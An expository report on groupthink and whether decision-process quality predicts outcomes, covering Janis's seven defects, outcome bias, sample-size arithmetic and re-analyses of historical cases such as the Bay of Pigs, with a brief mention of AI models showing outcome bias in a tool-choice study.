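# Does the quality of a decision process predict its outcome? Evidence from high-stakes organisations, and its use for AI release decisions

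## Groupthink and the seven process defects

Psychologists, political scientists and management researchers have long studied whether the way a group makes a decision predicts how the decision turns out. The question matters most where results arrive late or are irreversible, as in war, surgery, drug approval and, more recently, the release of powerful AI models.

Much of this work starts from the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink. In his 1971 article *Groupthink*, Janis asked how President Kennedy's very able advisers could have approved the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and he attributed the failure to the group rather than to any one member. He defined groupthink as a state in which a group's striving for agreement overrides its realistic appraisal of the options. He called the pressure towards agreement concurrence-seeking and considered it the core of groupthink.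 Janis published a book on the subject in 1972 and a revised edition in 1982. In 1977, he and Leon Mann published a broader theory of decision-making, which set out the standards for a sound process that later researchers turned into scores.

### From group conditions to a poor result

According to groupthink theory, certain antecedents bring on concurrence-seeking, which produces eight visible symptoms of groupthink. These in turn are said to lead to seven defects in the decision process, which lower the chance of a successful outcome. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993), a critical review, reproduces this sequence from Janis and Mann's book.

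The first antecedent is cohesiveness, the members' attachment to one another and to the group. Janis thought groupthink required a fair degree of cohesiveness, but that cohesiveness alone was not enough. A cohesive group becomes vulnerable when the organisation around it has certain faults: the group is isolated from outsiders, leaders have no tradition of impartiality, no norms require methodical procedures, and members share a background and an ideology. The situation can add to the danger when members face an outside threat with little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, or when their confidence is low because they have recently failed, find the task too hard, or see no morally acceptable way out.

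Janis added to this list of antecedents as he studied more cases. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) recounts that he began in 1972 with four (cohesiveness, insulation, a lack of impartial leadership and a lack of methodical procedures). He then inferred two more, homogeneity and high stress, from the Watergate cover-up, and added low self-esteem last. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but Watergate cannot also serve as an independent test of the antecedents Janis took from it.

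Janis proposed that closeness and stress produce agreement because members support one another to protect their self-esteem and composure, especially when they share responsibility for a grave choice. A shared belief that nothing can go wrong makes a risk easier to bear. In his account, a member absorbs the group's norms and comes to believe that the plan is sound. Janis distinguished this from hiding doubts for fear of punishment, such as losing a job.

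*Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) lists the eight symptoms of groupthink in the three categories that Janis used in 1982. Members overestimate their group through an illusion of invulnerability and an unquestioned belief in its morality. They close their minds by explaining away warnings together and holding stereotyped views of outsiders. They also push towards uniformity by censoring their own doubts, sharing an illusion of unanimity, putting direct pressure on dissenters, and sometimes appointing themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader and the rest of the group.

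### The seven defects

Symptoms concern how members treat one another and what they believe about themselves, while defects are work that the group left undone or did badly. If a director keeps quiet about a flood risk and the board approves the site without reviewing that risk, the director's silence is a symptom and the missing review is a defect. Defects are usually easier to establish from documents, because minutes are more likely to record which options a board discussed than what a silent member was thinking.

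Take an invented company whose board is deciding whether to open a new chemical plant. Most directors favour a site beside a river.

| Defect | What the group does | At the chemical company |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete survey of alternatives | Discusses a few options, often only two, without canvassing the range | The board compares the riverside plant with doing nothing and never considers enlarging an existing plant |
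| Incomplete survey of objectives | Does not work out everything the decision should achieve, or which values it touches | Directors discuss cost and output but not the safety of the town's drinking water |
| Unexamined risks of the preferred choice | Does not go back over its favourite when drawbacks come to light | An engineer reports that the river floods, and nobody reopens the case for the site |
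| Rejected options not reconsidered | Leaves a discarded option discarded, without asking whether its costs could come down | The board dropped an inland site over rail charges and ignores it when the charges fall |
| Poor information search | Makes little effort to get estimates from people who could supply them | Nobody asks the company's own safety staff what a leak would cost |
| Biased processing of information | Welcomes facts that favour the preferred choice and discounts the rest | Directors accept a rosy demand forecast at once and pick apart a gloomy one of equal quality |
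| No contingency plans | Does not prepare for foreseeable setbacks | The board has no plan for a permit that arrives a year late |

Janis's 1971 article listed only six of these, leaving out the survey of objectives. The addition matters because a group can study its options thoroughly against the wrong goals. The wording of the third defect also varies. In the diagram that Aldag and Fuller reproduce, it is a failure to *re-examine* the preferred choice, while in Rose's list from the 1982 book it is a failure to examine the risks of that choice. A board that studied the flood risk once and never returned to it after the engineer's report would have the defect under the first wording but might not under the second. Researchers who want two coders to score a case the same way have to settle such points beforehand.

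Janis and Mann also stated the seven defects in positive form, as seven things a careful decision-maker does. *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986), a thesis on manufacturers that were opening or expanding plants, quotes these criteria in full. A process that meets them is called vigilant decision-making. Janis and Mann asked for vigilance only within the decision-maker's abilities and capacity to process information, so a board does not fail for missing what no board could have known. They also regarded vigilance as a matter of degree, and suggested rating each criterion on a scale from zero to about ten. They claimed only that vigilance gives decision-makers a better chance of meeting their objectives.

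Even these criteria are arguably too demanding. Tait compares them with Herbert Simon's account of "satisficing", in which people consider options one at a time and take the first that meets a minimum standard. A satisficing board would stop at the first adequate site. By Janis and Mann's criteria it would have surveyed its alternatives badly, but stopping may be sensible if each further survey takes a year and a great deal of money. Whether the criteria identify good decisions or only thorough ones therefore has to be checked against results.

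### Two links, which can come apart

For forecasting, the long chain reduces to two links. The first concerns whether cohesive, insulated or stressed groups with domineering leaders have more of the defects in their decision process. The second concerns whether decisions made with those defects turn out worse. Many arguments about whether groupthink is "real" are about the first link, but the second can hold even if the first fails.

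Defects in a decision process can predict failure even when a group's closeness does not. Suppose, using invented figures, that close-knit and loose groups both show serious defects in 40 per cent of their decisions, and that decisions with serious defects fail 60 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent. Both kinds of group then fail 42 per cent of the time. Knowing how close-knit a group is does not help a forecaster, but knowing whether a decision had serious defects helps a great deal, because those decisions fail twice as often. The defects also need not come from groupthink. A board may skip a flood survey because its members are tired, because it is short of money, or because one person decides everything.

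Even if cohesiveness leads to more serious defects, and those defects lead to more failures, the effect of cohesiveness on failures can be smaller than either of those effects. Suppose decisions fail 60 per cent of the time with serious defects and 30 per cent of the time without them. If cohesiveness raised the rate of serious defects from 30 to 50 per cent, and affected outcomes in no other way, the overall failure rate would rise only from 39 to 45 per cent. A small study that measured only cohesiveness and outcomes could easily miss that increase.

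The published evidence seems to divide along these lines. Esser found little support for cohesiveness as a cause of groupthink, but fairly consistent support for leaders pushing their own solution as a cause. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) found that features of the situation mattered very little to how well governments processed information, but that the quality of that processing was related to outcomes. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) tested only the link between process and outcome, by scoring presidential decisions for the seven defects and comparing the scores with the results.

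The finding on leadership is open to some doubt, though, because it may come from measuring the same thing twice. Aldag and Fuller point out that a leader who promotes one view and shuts down exploration of the others has, almost by definition, caused an incomplete survey of alternatives. The second link, from process to outcome, is less exposed to this objection if researchers measure the two separately. But it is vulnerable to outcome bias, because people who learn that a decision ended badly tend to infer that the group made it badly.

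Aldag and Fuller also distinguish a strong reading of Janis, in which all the elements of groupthink occur together and in order, from a weak one, in which some of them occur in some sequence. They found little support for the full model and knew of no study that had tested all of it. They thought the weak reading was too easy to satisfy, since pressure for consensus and belief in the rightness of a decision are common in ordinary groups. Janis held something close to the strong reading, writing in 1989 that an analyst must find practically all the symptoms, together with the antecedents and the defects, before diagnosing groupthink. These are serious problems for the idea of groupthink as a syndrome, but they weaken much less the narrower claim that a group which skips the seven tasks is more likely to get a bad result.

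### What process quality leaves out

Process quality here means how far a decision avoids the seven defects, regardless of its outcome. People can easily confuse it with other qualities they admire or distrust in a decision.

Agreement is not one of the seven defects, despite the theory's name. If directors study five sites and all come to prefer the same one, they have done nothing wrong by agreeing. A board that argues for a month over two sites without looking for a third, however, has made an incomplete survey of alternatives, which is one of the defects. Janis expected a cohesive group with well-defined roles and a tradition of critical inquiry to do better than any of its members working alone.

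Speed is separate too, though here the theory's critics have a point. For *Tell It Like It Is* (2014), Kelman, Sanders and colleagues interviewed twenty heads of US federal organisations below cabinet level, ten nominated as outstanding by experts and ten drawn at random. Both groups described fairly vigilant ways of deciding, with few differences between them. The outstanding executives stood out for the value they placed on decisiveness, and Kelman and colleagues suggest that "paralysis by analysis" may endanger government at least as much as groupthink does. The sample is tiny, the executives were describing their own conduct, and the experts' nominations reflect reputation rather than the outcomes of particular decisions. Still, if nearly everyone in a field is vigilant, vigilance cannot do much to distinguish the successful from the rest. Janis had conceded part of the critics' point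 in 1971, when he warned that airing objections openly could lead to long and harmful debate in a crisis that needed an immediate answer.

Kelman and colleagues also define vigilance partly by whether advisers have diverse knowledge and opinions. This report counts that diversity as an antecedent. A diverse board may be more likely to consider the inland site, but it earns credit for process only if it does so.

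Good intentions, formal procedures and expertise offer little protection against groupthink. An unquestioned belief in the group's own morality is one of the eight symptoms. President Johnson's advisers had civilian casualties on their checklist when they picked bombing targets in Vietnam, and Janis suspected that they took moral comfort from the checklist itself. The Bay of Pigs group was full of talent, and by Janis's account essentially the same people later handled the Cuban missile crisis well because they worked differently, if that account is right.

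A board could score well on all seven items and still miss a cleverer plant design that a more inventive group would have found. Aldag and Fuller compare judging a decision by its lack of defects to judging a football team by its lack of fumbles. The list should therefore be better at flagging likely failures than at picking out exceptional successes.

### Predicting, causing, explaining

Writers on groupthink move between three claims about process and outcome that need quite different evidence.

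The least demanding claim about process is that it helps to explain an outcome afterwards. For example, after a plant floods, investigators might read the minutes and find that nobody reconsidered the site. That may well be part of the explanation, but a single case cannot show how many boards did the same and never had a flood. Esser relays a warning by the political scientist Paul 't Hart that such casual use turns groupthink into a convenient label with little power to explain or predict.

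To show that process quality predicts outcomes, someone must score the process without knowing the result, for decisions that went well and decisions that went badly, and the scores must distinguish the two better than chance. Fandt, in *Encouraging Decision Vigilance Through Increased Accountability*, states that one can predict the quality of decisions from the procedures used to make them. But Fandt's experiment examined the first link, how accountability affects vigilance, and took the predictive claim from Janis and Mann as a premise.

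Most of the practical advice depends on the claim that a better process *causes* better outcomes. Janis offered nine remedies, including leaders who hold back their own preferences at the start, a devil's advocate, and a "second-chance" meeting where members air their remaining doubts before the choice becomes final. These are worthwhile only if changing the process changes the result, and a defect can predict failure without causing it. A chemical company short of cash may skip the flood survey and also fit cheap valves. If the valves then leak, the missing survey was a good warning sign, but commissioning one would not have stopped the leak.

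## Why a good process can end badly, and how strong a link to expect

A company can survey its site, plan for floods and still lose its plant to a storm that nobody could have forecast. Decision analysts consider this a basic point. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". Even a bet at good odds sometimes loses, so a better process can only make good outcomes more frequent. The size of that difference in frequency determines how many cases a study needs to detect it, and which published results look implausibly strong.

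### What comes between a decision and its result

The outcome of a decision depends partly on luck, however careful the process is. Where outcomes depend mostly on luck, even a large improvement in the process will make little visible difference to them.

A good process can also end badly because of an opponent. If two companies prepare equally carefully to bid for the same site, one of them still has to lose. Success in such a contest depends on how much better one side decides than the other, so a researcher who scores only one side cannot fully explain the result. A rival who learns of a good plan may also find a way round it.

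Failures in execution also weaken the link between process and outcome. Suppose that, without such failures, a good process would lead to success 87.5 per cent of the time and a poor one 62.5 per cent. If a fifth of all decisions fail in execution, regardless of their merits, those rates fall to 70 and 50 per cent, and the gap between them shrinks from 25 points to 20.

The difficulty of a problem can also affect both process and outcome. An organisation is more likely to call in experts and write contingency plans when it faces a hard problem, and hard problems go badly more often. As an invented example, suppose a careful process adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success on any problem, but organisations use it for 80 out of 100 hard problems and only 20 out of 100 easy ones. Comparing success rates across all 200 problems would then show a benefit of less than 20 points, because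 most of the problems handled carefully were hard.

| | Careful process | Poor process |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) | 6 of 20 succeed (30%) |
| Easy problems | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) | 56 of 80 succeed (70%) |
| All problems | 58 of 100 succeed (58%) | 62 of 100 succeed (62%) |

When hard and easy problems are combined, the careful decisions appear to do slightly worse. If the organisations had used the careful process for 75 hard problems and 25 easy ones, both columns would have shown 60 per cent and the benefit would not have been visible.

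The remedy is to compare cases of similar difficulty. According to *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making* (2005), New York's health department has published both observed and risk-adjusted death rates since 1994 for every cardiologist in the state who performs coronary angioplasty, a procedure that opens narrowed arteries. This adjustment needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the result. Doctors can use a patient's age and illnesses, but people who study foreign crises or corporate strategy have no measure as standard.

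Difficulty can also make the correlation between process and outcome too high. A crisis with a two-day deadline leaves little time to survey the options and is dangerous in itself, so hasty decisions and bad results would go together even if surveying more options made no difference. Without some measure of difficulty, it is hard to know whether a raw correlation is too low or too high.

### How large a correlation, and how many cases

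Take the figures of 70 and 50 per cent again, with equal numbers of good and poor processes. In practice this is a large benefit, one extra success for every five decisions. Yet the correlation, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the relation is perfect, is only about 0.20. For two groups of equal size it is half the difference in success rates, divided by the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate:

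0.10 / √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.20

Even if good processes never failed and poor ones succeeded half the time, the correlation would be only 0.58. Finer scores, which separate an adequate process from an excellent one, can raise the correlation somewhat, but it would be much above 0.6 only if luck, opponents and execution had little effect on outcomes.

To detect the difference between 70 and 50 per cent, a study needs about 93 decisions in each group. That gives it 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real, on a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The calculation is:

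(1.96 × √0.48 + 0.84 × √0.46)² / 0.20² ≈ 93

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. The 0.48 is twice 0.6 × 0.4, and the 0.46 is 0.7 × 0.3 plus 0.5 × 0.5.

Researchers who code historical decisions rarely have 186 of them. Herek and colleagues, for instance, had 19 crises, and with that many cases only a correlation above about 0.46 is statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.20, a study of that size has roughly a one-in-eight chance of a significant result, and any significant positive correlation it finds will be more than double the true one. A significant finding from so few cases is therefore better evidence that a link exists than of how strong it is.

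This arithmetic assumes perfect measurement. In reality coders disagree about whether a group surveyed its alternatives, and historians disagree about whether a crisis ended well. Statisticians express the quality of a measure as its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between cases. Random error shrinks a correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. If process scores have a reliability of 0.7 and outcome scores 0.6, a true correlation of 0.50 appears as

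0.50 × √(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.32

A true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.13. Detecting it would take about 465 decisions in all, instead of about 190.

### Rare disasters

Suppose disasters follow 2 per cent of decisions made by a good process and 6 per cent of those made by a poor one. A poor process then triples the risk, but the same formula gives a much larger sample:

(1.96 × √0.0768 + 0.84 × √0.076)² / 0.04² ≈ 375

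That is 375 decisions in each group, or 750 in all, with about 30 disasters expected among them. In a field with few organisations and few disasters, researchers may never collect a sample that large.

A single disaster is nevertheless fairly strong evidence of a poor process. If a good and a poor process seemed equally likely at first, one disaster raises the chance of a poor process to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 75 per cent. A decision that ends without disaster lowers that chance only from 50 to 49 per cent. It would take about 26 such decisions, all made by the same organisation in the same way, to offset one disaster. A clean record over a handful of decisions is therefore very weak evidence of a good process.

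The 75 per cent figure depends on how common poor processes are, though. If only one process in ten is poor, the same disaster raises the probability that this one was poor from 10 to 25 per cent, so a sound process with bad luck is still the more likely explanation.

### Outcome bias and hindsight

Baron and Hershey accept inferring the quality of a decision from its result when the judge knows little else. If all anyone knows is that a space shuttle exploded, a badly made decision is a reasonable first guess. But once the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew, the result adds no information about the quality of the decision, and marking the decision down for it is outcome bias. Hindsight bias is a related error about probabilities. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had learned an outcome overestimated how likely it would have seemed to people who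 had not. Baron and Hershey told their participants the probabilities to measure outcome bias separately from hindsight bias.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated fifteen medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8 per cent of patients. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, the gap averaged 0.70. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but those seven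 also rated decisions more favourably when the outcome was good.

A second experiment, with 41 students and a scale from −30 to 30, produced average gaps of 3.5 to 5 points. Students might still have suspected that a doctor knew more than the description mentioned, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty students rated a man who turned down a certain 200 dollars for an 80 per cent chance of 300. They rated him 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he declined a gamble, they rated him higher if it would have lost. In the fourth experiment, with 29 students, the doctor did not perform the operation and knew only what the students knew. After Baron and Hershey excluded the ratings of anyone who thought that outcomes should count, a smaller bias of 2.9 points remained.

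The fifth experiment is the most telling because the bias went against the better decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose between two decks of cards for them, where a red card won 20 dollars. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the deck is short of red ones, than after a red card. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. The other half did not change their minds. No student saw both endings, so none could have guessed the purpose by comparing them.

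These were small samples from one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the gap was 0.77. Unlike the original students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count, so some may have understood the question differently. But among the 44 who thought it should not count, the gap was still 0.64, with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). Neither study included a group that read no ending, so it is unclear how much success raises ratings and how much failure lowers them.

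The bias may not extend to every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* retested a finding that chance results affect how ethical a decision looks, and did not reproduce it in the main analysis the researchers had specified in advance.

Expertise does not seem to protect reviewers much from outcome bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The reviewers relied on their own sense of reasonable practice, which may have left more room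 for the bias than a list of specific criteria would.

### How a known ending inflates the correlation

A researcher who codes a famous crisis probably knows how it ended, as did the participants when they wrote their memoirs. In 1975 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested how such knowledge affects people's accounts of their own group. According to *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias* (Moody, 2005), 60 students worked in groups on a financial puzzle for half an hour. Staw then told some groups that they had done well and others that they had not, regardless of their actual performance. Members who believed they had succeeded described their group and themselves more favourably.

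In *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, McElroy (1979) explains that when survey respondents know their group's results, their descriptions of how it worked may reflect their own theory of why groups succeed. A correlation between those descriptions and the group's performance is then little evidence of what the group did. *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, a replication, included student groups that had worked together for twelve weeks. That history made less difference than the researchers had expected to how much knowing the results swayed members' descriptions.

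Moody combined 43 comparisons from experiments of this type, with 4,013 participants in all. Good news about performance raised ratings by an average of 0.65 standard deviations compared with bad news, and by 0.86 when people rated groups. All the experiments were laboratory studies of undergraduates, and most raters had no history with the people they rated, so the figures may not carry over exactly to historians or executives.

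This effect is large enough to inflate correlations substantially. Suppose that 60 per cent of cases succeed, and that coders who know the endings score the successful ones 0.65 standard deviations higher than they otherwise would. If process quality has no connection with outcomes, their scores will still correlate with outcomes at about 0.3. If the true correlation is 0.20, the observed one will be about 0.47, just enough to reach significance with 19 cases. These figures probably overstate the problem, because Moody's standard deviations mostly reflect disagreement among people who had watched the same performance. Real decisions differ more from one another, so the same bias would be a smaller fraction of the spread. Even so, when coders knew the endings, we should expect a moderate correlation whether the true link was modest or absent.

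In Moody's analysis, the shift was 0.98 standard deviations for general evaluations but 0.52 for reports of specific behaviour, so asking whether the board considered a third site is safer than asking how well it deliberated. High inter-rater reliability does not rule out bias, since two coders who both know the outcome can be biased in the same direction. Blind coding deals with the coders' own bias, but not with bias that participants wrote into the documents after the event. Minutes and memos from before the result are therefore better evidence than memoirs.

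Using AI models to score decisions would not by itself remove the bias that comes from knowing the outcome. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), eleven AI models wrote lessons from a task in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with both tools' full records, and chose a tool for the next run. It picked the less reliable tool 11.6 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent when it read an irrelevant note instead. The effect varied widely between models and was below 10 percentage points for five of them. An instruction to judge the decision only on the information available beforehand reduced the overall figure to 7.5 per cent. Choosing a tool differs from scoring a decision, but the result is a reason to hide the outcome from AI coders too.

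### When more process is not worth having

A careful decision process takes time and money, and each further round of study tends to add less. Suppose a successful plant is worth £10 million, and each round costs £400,000 in fees and delayed sales. The first round raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent, which is worth £1 million. The second raises it to 65 per cent, worth £500,000. A third would raise it to 67 per cent, worth only £200,000, so the board should skip it. A researcher who counts successful plants would still count the third round as an improvement, even though it lowers expected profit. Delay might also let a rival buy the inland site first. Field studies have tested whether companies that decide quickly do worse.

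People seem to reward thoroughness even when it is useless. In one of the cases in Baron and Hershey's second experiment, a woman had a 5 per cent chance of a curable cancer, and she and her doctor had agreed to treat it at once only if the probability reached 20 per cent. Even a positive result on the available X-ray would have raised it only to about 17 per cent. The test was also costly and carried some danger, so skipping it was the right decision. On the scale from −30 to 30, students gave doctors who ordered the test average ratings of 11 and 17, depending on whether the woman turned out to have cancer, and gave doctors who skipped it −9 and −1. A coder working through the seven defects could easily make the same mistake by recording the missing test as a poor information search. The sensible standard is whether the information could have changed the choice and was worth the expense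 and danger of getting it.

How much an organisation should spend on a decision process depends mainly on what can go wrong and whether anyone can undo it. If a good process cuts the chance of a disaster from 6 to 2 per cent, and the disaster would cost £100 million, the process is worth up to £4 million per decision. For the same reduction in the chance of a mishap that the company could put right for £1 million, it is worth up to £40,000. The calculation should also subtract what people lose while they wait, which can be a lot when the process delays a useful medicine.

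## Case studies of disasters and successes

Janis developed groupthink theory from a small set of decisions by American leaders, most of which ended badly. His 1972 book covered four disasters: Admiral Kimmel's failure to prepare for Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, President Truman's decision to send troops into North Korea in 1950, President Kennedy's approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and President Johnson's escalation of the Vietnam War from 1964 to 1967. In 1982 he added President Nixon's cover-up of the Watergate burglary. For contrast, he studied two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

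Some of Janis's evidence closely matches the seven defects. Kennedy's advisers believed that obsolete bombers could destroy Cuba's air force and that a small brigade of exiles could hold a beachhead. Both beliefs were wrong, and by Janis's account nobody in the group questioned the CIA's planners about them, which is an example of poor information search. In 1964, some of Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to peace talks. They had no contingency plan, and when someone asked what would happen if six weeks was not enough, the answer was that another four weeks would be.

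Other episodes show the symptoms of groupthink. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, set out strong objections to the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memorandum but said little in meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside and told him not to press the matter. When the president asked the group to vote, he did not call on Schlesinger. Before Pearl Harbor, Admiral Kimmel's intelligence chief told him that the navy had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, and Kimmel joked that they might be sailing round a headland at Honolulu.

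These stories make the theory easy to believe. But leaders whose decisions turn out well presumably also joke about warnings and lose patience with dissenters, and historians have less reason to write about those cases.

### What a collection of disasters can show

Suppose governments make 1,000 major decisions, 100 fail, and 80 of those failures had serious defects in the decision process. Whether defects predict failure depends on how common they were among the 900 successes. The invented figures below show two possibilities.

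| | Successes with defects | Failure rate with defects | Failure rate without defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects predict nothing | 720 of 900 | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Defects predict failure well | 180 of 900 | 80 of 260 (31%) | 20 of 740 (3%) |

A researcher who studied only the failures would find defects in four out of five cases either way.

Two of Janis's seven cases were successes, and they were the only two he judged free of groupthink. If process and outcome were unrelated, a match this exact would occur by chance only once in 21 times. That would be barely statistically significant if Janis had judged each process without knowing how the decision turned out, but he knew every outcome. He also chose the cases himself. Medical researchers often start from outcomes too, comparing patients who have a disease with people who don't, but they need a systematic way to choose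 the healthy group.

Aldag and Fuller argue that the focus on fiascoes prevents researchers from generalising to ordinary decisions. They add that without successes for comparison, researchers cannot even say what causes fiascoes. They also object to words such as "victims", "symptoms" and "defects", which they say encourage researchers and participants to look for something wrong.

Janis had anticipated part of this criticism. *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1992) quotes his view that historical cases are useful for "hypothesis construction", and notes that he wanted controlled experiments to establish cause and effect. That is a fair defence of the 1972 book, but a weaker one of his later work because, as Aldag and Fuller point out, his 1989 book discussed groupthink without citing any of the experiments.

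Janis also suggested a stricter method for case studies, in which the researcher lists every known chain of causes that could have produced a disaster and looks for evidence of each. Aldag and Fuller knew of no groupthink study that had used it. They added that a researcher could still "confirm" the wrong chain if the right one was not on the list.

Hensley and Griffin's 1986 analysis, described by Esser, used strict rules of evidence to look for groupthink in a single case. In 1977, Kent State University's trustees decided to build a gymnasium annex on part of the site where National Guardsmen had shot students in 1970. Hensley and Griffin required at least two examples before they counted a symptom as present, never used the same example for two symptoms, and dropped evidence from any source whose validity another source questioned. They still found all seven antecedents of groupthink and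 seven of its eight symptoms, but only four of the seven defects in decision-making. Such rules make it harder to find groupthink in every case, but they do not show how often it occurs in decisions that go well.

### New analyses of Janis's cases

In 1979, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested Janis's classification against evidence that Janis had not used. He analysed public statements by leaders in three of the groupthink cases (North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) and two of the successes (the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis). Leaders in the groupthink cases spoke about the issues in simpler terms and referred more favourably to the United States and its allies. Contrary to the theory, they did not speak more negatively about Communist states.

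Tetlock thought the results agreed well with Janis's, and he suggested that public statements might be a poor guide to what leaders thought of their opponents. That is plausible, but the same doubt applies to the findings that supported Janis. A president who wants public backing for a war has good reason to simplify the issues, whatever his advisers say in private. The analysis therefore shows that the difference between Janis's two groups of cases was not just his impression, but not necessarily that leaders made the decisions differently.

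In 1989, Clark McCauley reexamined Janis's own case descriptions and divided the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's group first decided quickly that the Soviet missiles in Cuba called for a tough military response. It then considered carefully what form the response should take, and chose a naval blockade. McCauley classified the first decision as groupthink and the second as free of it. If he was right, one of Janis's two successes began with groupthink. A defender of Janis can reply that the careful second stage kept the first from leading to a bad outcome, but there is no way to test this.

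McCauley checked the eight decisions for eight antecedents. Cohesiveness and external threat were present in every decision, so neither could distinguish the groupthink decisions from the others. Aldag and Fuller counted the other six antecedents and found 21 of a possible 36 in the six groupthink decisions (58 per cent) and 5 of 12 in the two other decisions (42 per cent). Watergate, which had all six, accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the figure for the groupthink decisions falls to 15 of 30 (50 per cent). Pearl Harbor, a disaster, had fewer antecedents than either the blockade decision or the Marshall Plan.

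The most useful antecedents in McCauley's analysis were insulation, a leader who promotes one option, and members with similar backgrounds. An organisation can change all three, because they concern how it sets up and runs a group.

### The Q-sort of ten decisions

*Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992) is the most ambitious re-analysis. It covers Janis's seven cases and three others that he had suspected of groupthink but never studied closely: the British government's appeasement of Nazi Germany in 1938 and 1939, and the American missions to rescue the crew of the merchant ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the hostages in Iran in 1980.

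They used a Q-sort to compare such different groups. A coder sorts cards, each with a statement about how a group works, into piles from least to most characteristic of the group. Each pile usually takes a fixed number of cards, with most in the middle, so a coder who dislikes a decision cannot give the group the worst score on everything and has to choose which statements fit it best. Researchers can then convert the card positions to numbers and correlate one group's pattern with another's, or with the pattern they would expect from a perfect example of groupthink.

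*The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research* (Peterson, Owens and Martorana, 1999) describes a version of the Q-sort with 100 statements, designed as a common language for comparing groups across observers and periods. For each decision in the 1992 study, coders sorted the cards from the point of view of someone who had written a book or article about it. Tetlock and colleagues then compared the results with ideal patterns for groupthink, other kinds of poor decision-making and vigilant decision-making.

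| Decision | McCauley's antecedents, out of eight | Q-sort result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | 8 | Groupthink | Failure |
| Vietnam escalation | 6 | Groupthink | Failure |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 | Groupthink | Failure |
| Entry into North Korea | 5 | Groupthink | Failure |
| Pearl Harbor | 3 | Groupthink | Failure |
| Appeasement | Not studied | Groupthink | Failure |
| Cuban missile crisis | 6 for the military response, 5 for the blockade | Vigilant | Success |
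| Marshall Plan | 4 | Vigilant | Success |
| *Mayaguez* rescue | Not studied | Mostly vigilant | Disappointing |
| Iran hostage rescue | Not studied | Mostly vigilant | Disappointing |

The Q-sort confirmed Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. This supports his classification better than another reading of his own descriptions would have, but it is not independent of the outcomes, because the coders used accounts by writers who knew how each decision had ended. Some of those writers may also have read Janis.

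Tetlock and colleagues also used the statistical method LISREL to estimate the strength of the links in Janis's causal chain. They found strong links from organisational and procedural faults to concurrence-seeking, from concurrence-seeking to the symptoms, and from the symptoms to the defects. The links from cohesiveness and from a stressful situation were weak. According to Esser, this analysis stopped at the defects, so it tested only the link from group conditions to process. Ten cases are also very few for a model with this many parts.

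Janis's choice of cases may partly explain why cohesiveness and stress did not account for differences between them. Presidents' inner circles tend to be close-knit, and all these groups faced grave decisions. A factor that hardly varies cannot explain differences between cases, however much it matters. Janis had also called cohesiveness necessary but not sufficient, which is consistent with finding it in both successes and failures.

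Watergate is harder to reconcile with that defence. Bertram Raven argued in 1974 that Nixon's men did not much like one another, and that loyalty to Nixon and a strong wish to belong to his circle held them together. Janis replied that Raven had looked at twelve people, but that a core of five, who did get on at the time, had made the real decisions. He may have been right about the five, but if researchers can redraw a group's boundary after the event until its members are close, no case can be evidence against the role of cohesiveness.

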